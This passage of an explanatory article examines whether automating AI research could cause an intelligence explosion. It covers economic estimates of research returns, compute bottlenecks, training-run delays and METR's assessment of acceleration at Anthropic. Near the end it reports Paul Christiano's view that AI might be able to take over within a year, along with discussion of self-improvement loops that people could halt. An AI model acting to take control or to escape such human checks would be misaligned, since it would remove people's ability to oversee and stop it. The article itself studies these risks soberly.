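The table also shows that an r above 1 is not enough for an explosion within months, which also depends on how fast research is going when AI takes over. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AIs that good cost about as much to run as today's AIs. They calculate that an r between 1.2 and 1.9 would then make progress ten times faster than at present within about a year and a half, if no other bottleneck appeared.

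Ord cautions that because A stands for efficiency in this equation, an explosion in A is an explosion in the amount of AI labour and does not require the AIs to become more intelligent. He treats this as something like a lower bound, since AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so all the estimates come from years when people did nearly all of it. Dividing Jones's equation by A shows that efficiency grows at the rate c·L^a/A^b. This rate stays steady only if L^a and A^b grow equally fast, which means that

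r = a/b = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

Much of the data on efficiency comes from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. Its researchers estimated in 2022 that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every nine months. In 2024 they compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard had halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

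The best-known argument that r is above 1 is Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They drew on several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers. Software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, so they concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They argued that the first AIs able to do all of AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even with fixed compute.

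In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compared a new estimate with the earlier ones. The earlier estimates include those by Eth and Davidson, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also for Epoch AI (2025).

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
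| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below 1. The estimates also aren't independent, because several reuse the same records of progress. They are good evidence against the claim that diminishing returns must stop the loop, but much weaker evidence that an explosion would follow automation.

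### Efficiency and capability

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thought this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the research output that AI gets from a unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute is spread over more tasks, with no increase in the supply of AI labour. A self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns on both to exceed 1.

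Tadepalli combined four estimates into an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, which means the same compute produced about 2.5 times as much output each year as the year before. Research staff at the leading laboratories grew at a rate of 0.86, or by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

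Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes for each leading model. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The calculation goes like this:

1. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 a year.
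2. An earlier study attributed 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more compute. Only the software part counts if compute is fixed.
3. Tadepalli estimated from METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Together with the first two steps, this makes the human-only share shrink at a rate of about 1.16 a year.
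4. How fast that share has to shrink depends on how well progress on some tasks makes up for delays on others. With Tadepalli's main assumption about this, the required rate is 0.39 × 0.86, or about 0.34.

Dividing 1.16 by 0.34 gives capability returns of about 3.45, far above the threshold, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. But this estimate is optimistic under Tadepalli's own assumptions. A simulation that drew each input at random from its plausible range gave a median of 2.01, because two important inputs could vary further down than up.

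Capability returns were above 1 in 85 percent of these random draws and efficiency returns in 56 percent, but both were above 1 in only 49 percent. Tadepalli warned against reading the 49 percent figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen. The more robust result is that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of draws. On this model, if self-improvement stalls, the more likely reason is that AI labour doesn't get cheaper fast enough.

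Efficiency is also the quantity researchers know least about. The prices of open models suggest that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, which would make r about 1.4. Another of the four estimates comes from researchers who retrained old kinds of network with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and found that nearly all of it came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training. Changes whose benefits don't depend on scale improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold over the whole period, which would make r about 0.1.

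This is a serious problem for the idea of an explosion driven by software alone. If past innovations helped mainly because companies kept building larger models, the same research might yield much less once compute stopped growing. Still, the low figure concerns training, while the supply of AI researchers depends on the cost of running a model, which the price data measure. Those data come from a few models between April 2024 and November 2025, whereas the figure for research staff covers a longer period.

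### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, which many sceptics consider the main bottleneck. Researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea for a better training method works. A laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers and the same compute could write a thousand times as many proposals, but it would have to test them with the same chips.

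How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows what happens in a standard economic model when research labour rises a thousandfold while compute for experiments stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
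| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 266 |

With an elasticity below 1, output has a ceiling however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. Above 1 it has none.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two models gave conflicting results. In the basic model, the elasticity is above 1, meaning that compute and labour are substitutes. The other model allows for useful experiments getting larger as the leading AI models do. In that model, there is almost no substitution, and a shortage of compute could prevent an intelligence explosion.

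The disagreement is about how large an experiment must be to be informative. If researchers can tell from a small model whether a method will work in a large one, better software lets a laboratory run more tests on the same chips. If a test is informative only at a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, say a hundredth, each test needs more compute as the largest runs grow. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI might find better ways to do so. But they accept that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle this, especially since compute and staff grew together for most of that time.

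Experiments also affect the estimates of r, which are usually calculated as if all past progress came from researchers, although their compute was growing too. Suppose compute for experiments quadrupled every year, a growth rate of 1.39, and that compute and labour mattered equally. Total research input then grew at 1.12, the average of 1.39 and labour's 0.86, and Tadepalli's r of 1.07 falls to 0.82. In an explosion with fixed compute, only the labour half of the input can grow, which halves r again to 0.41. If better software also reduces the compute that experiments need to the same degree, a similar calculation gives 0.58. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that even a small bottleneck could push an r slightly above 1 below that threshold.

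The broadest recent attempt to combine these effects is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists. It breaks the feedback into separate links and examines whether together they are strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and a co-author say that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. An acceleration could stop for lack of data or of compute for training, experiments or running the AIs, or because AI got better only at the narrow skills that research uses. They did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their numerical estimates as very loose and a first draft.

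### The time a training run takes

Even with unlimited ideas and chips, developers would still have to train each new model. Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can take three months or more. If AIs could improve only through such runs, they would get about four chances a year to use what they had learned.

Ord's mathematics shows that when gains feed back only after a fixed delay, ability can grow faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A². If the gains feed back continuously, ability reaches infinity after one unit of time. If they feed back only at the end of each round, so that each round adds A² to A, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. With three-month rounds, that would be a three-millionfold gain in fifteen months.

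A minimum training time therefore rules out growth to infinity but not an explosion in the ordinary sense. A fast takeoff would, however, need either very large gains from each new model or some way around the delay. Eth and Davidson suggest that more efficient methods could shorten each run. With a tenfold gain in training efficiency, a laboratory can finish a ninety-day run in nine days or use the full ninety days to train a better model, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run, which takes less time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either method could help.

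### What the laboratories report

By 2026 AI was doing enough of the work at the leading companies to allow some direct observations. According to figures that Chan and colleagues collected, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

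OpenAI has said that AI assists practically every part of the company, including through agents that help train, evaluate and secure its future models. Its report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* describes how its researchers work. Willison (2026) thought the report's best evidence was a chart of how coding agents had changed daily work at OpenAI during the year. These descriptions are harder to compare over time than Anthropic's percentages. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that the company's experienced staff can complete in hours or days.

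None of these figures measures how much faster research is going, because the work that AI can't do still limits the pace. The same problem came up when Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer how much AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code they produced. A commenter pointed out that if coding and other work were needed in fixed proportions, and each had taken up half of the researchers' time, useful code output could at most double. A larger increase would mean either that researchers could replace other work with code or that some of the extra code was worth little.

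Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. In an early 2025 trial, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it made them faster. AI has since improved so much that the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the trial still shows that self-reports can be wrong. In May 2026, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, citing its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

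### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

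METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The published evidence rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index uses a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so models can be compared on one scale even if they were run on different benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To look for acceleration, analysts fit a line with one bend to the scores over time and divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it.

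METR got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, meaning that Anthropic had made nearly two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the ratio to 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

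METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. Anthropic said the material could help its competitors go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say where they depended on missing evidence. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

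The redactions matter most for the 80 percent figure because they remove METR's reasons for it, while some published data support the doubling. Anthropic's own figures were also close to a doubling. Its public risk report of August 2026 described a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report.

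Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

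### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

To double overall progress, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) If better software and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before to double the total. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and the compute for experiments hasn't grown any faster, tripling software progress takes nine times as much labour.

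Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra estimated that the original requirement was four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guessed that it had reached about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold. The two figures roughly agree, but one comes from a rough model and the other from the kind of self-report that METR had found unreliable.

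Tadepalli replied in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026). A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that extra compute deserves part of the credit. In one model that Tadepalli used, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tripling software progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stays on its old path, but three times as much of each is enough if research compute rises as fast as labour. Counting the added compute, Tadepalli put AI's share of the acceleration below half. This estimate doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company can use more compute for experiments without making its final training runs grow faster. But the estimate depends on how much research compute Anthropic actually added.

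Other sceptics doubt the size of the acceleration. The technology writer Ramez Naam questioned whether an earlier jump in Anthropic's index, at Claude Mythos Preview, was as large as it appeared. Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which make up most of the index, than to the tests that outsiders use. Mythos may also have been unusually large for its time. If so, some of the jump came from a single increase in model size, and fitting a line with one bend to the data can make such a step look like a lasting change of slope.

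In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the public models alone allow this reading, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. The unreleased models do make a single step less likely, but the objection about internal benchmarks still applies because Anthropic tests them in the same way. The ratio of 1.4 across all companies also leaves room for a much smaller acceleration.

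### What AI researchers expected in 2026

METR's assessment surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual, gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026), Christiano thought AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon and might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

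Christiano's forecast is compatible with his earlier view, since his gradual takeoff was always a fast one by ordinary standards.

Chan and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They judge that the gains so far have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. People inside the companies have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but they have a stake in how others see their progress. The group's forecasts are informed guesses about r and the bottlenecks, not measurements of them.

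### A faster pace and a self-sustaining loop

Most of the lasting gains at AI laboratories come when a company trains a new model, whereas the loop Yudkowsky described in 2002 involved an AI rewriting its own design. Experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine come closer to his idea, but they changed only the software around a model.

People still take part in AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and states that "we are not there yet". By Anthropic's figures for August 2026, about three quarters of its research and development work still needed more than high-level supervision. People also decide how much compute to buy and when to train a model, so they could slow or stop the self-improvement loop.

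Whether the acceleration can sustain itself matters more for the early argument, and Jones's equation shows how a real speed-up can fade. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive but then got no better at research, software progress would speed up at once. The easy ideas would also run out faster, however, and the growth rate would gradually return to its earlier level. With r at 1.07, software would end up about twelve times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

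In that case, AI would have caused a large gain without a continuing explosion. Someone measuring the pace during the first year might see the same doubling that METR found. To distinguish such a gain from an explosion, researchers would need to know whether AI's contribution keeps growing fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of the work, without ever larger additions of staff and compute. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers, and how quickly their software is becoming more efficient.
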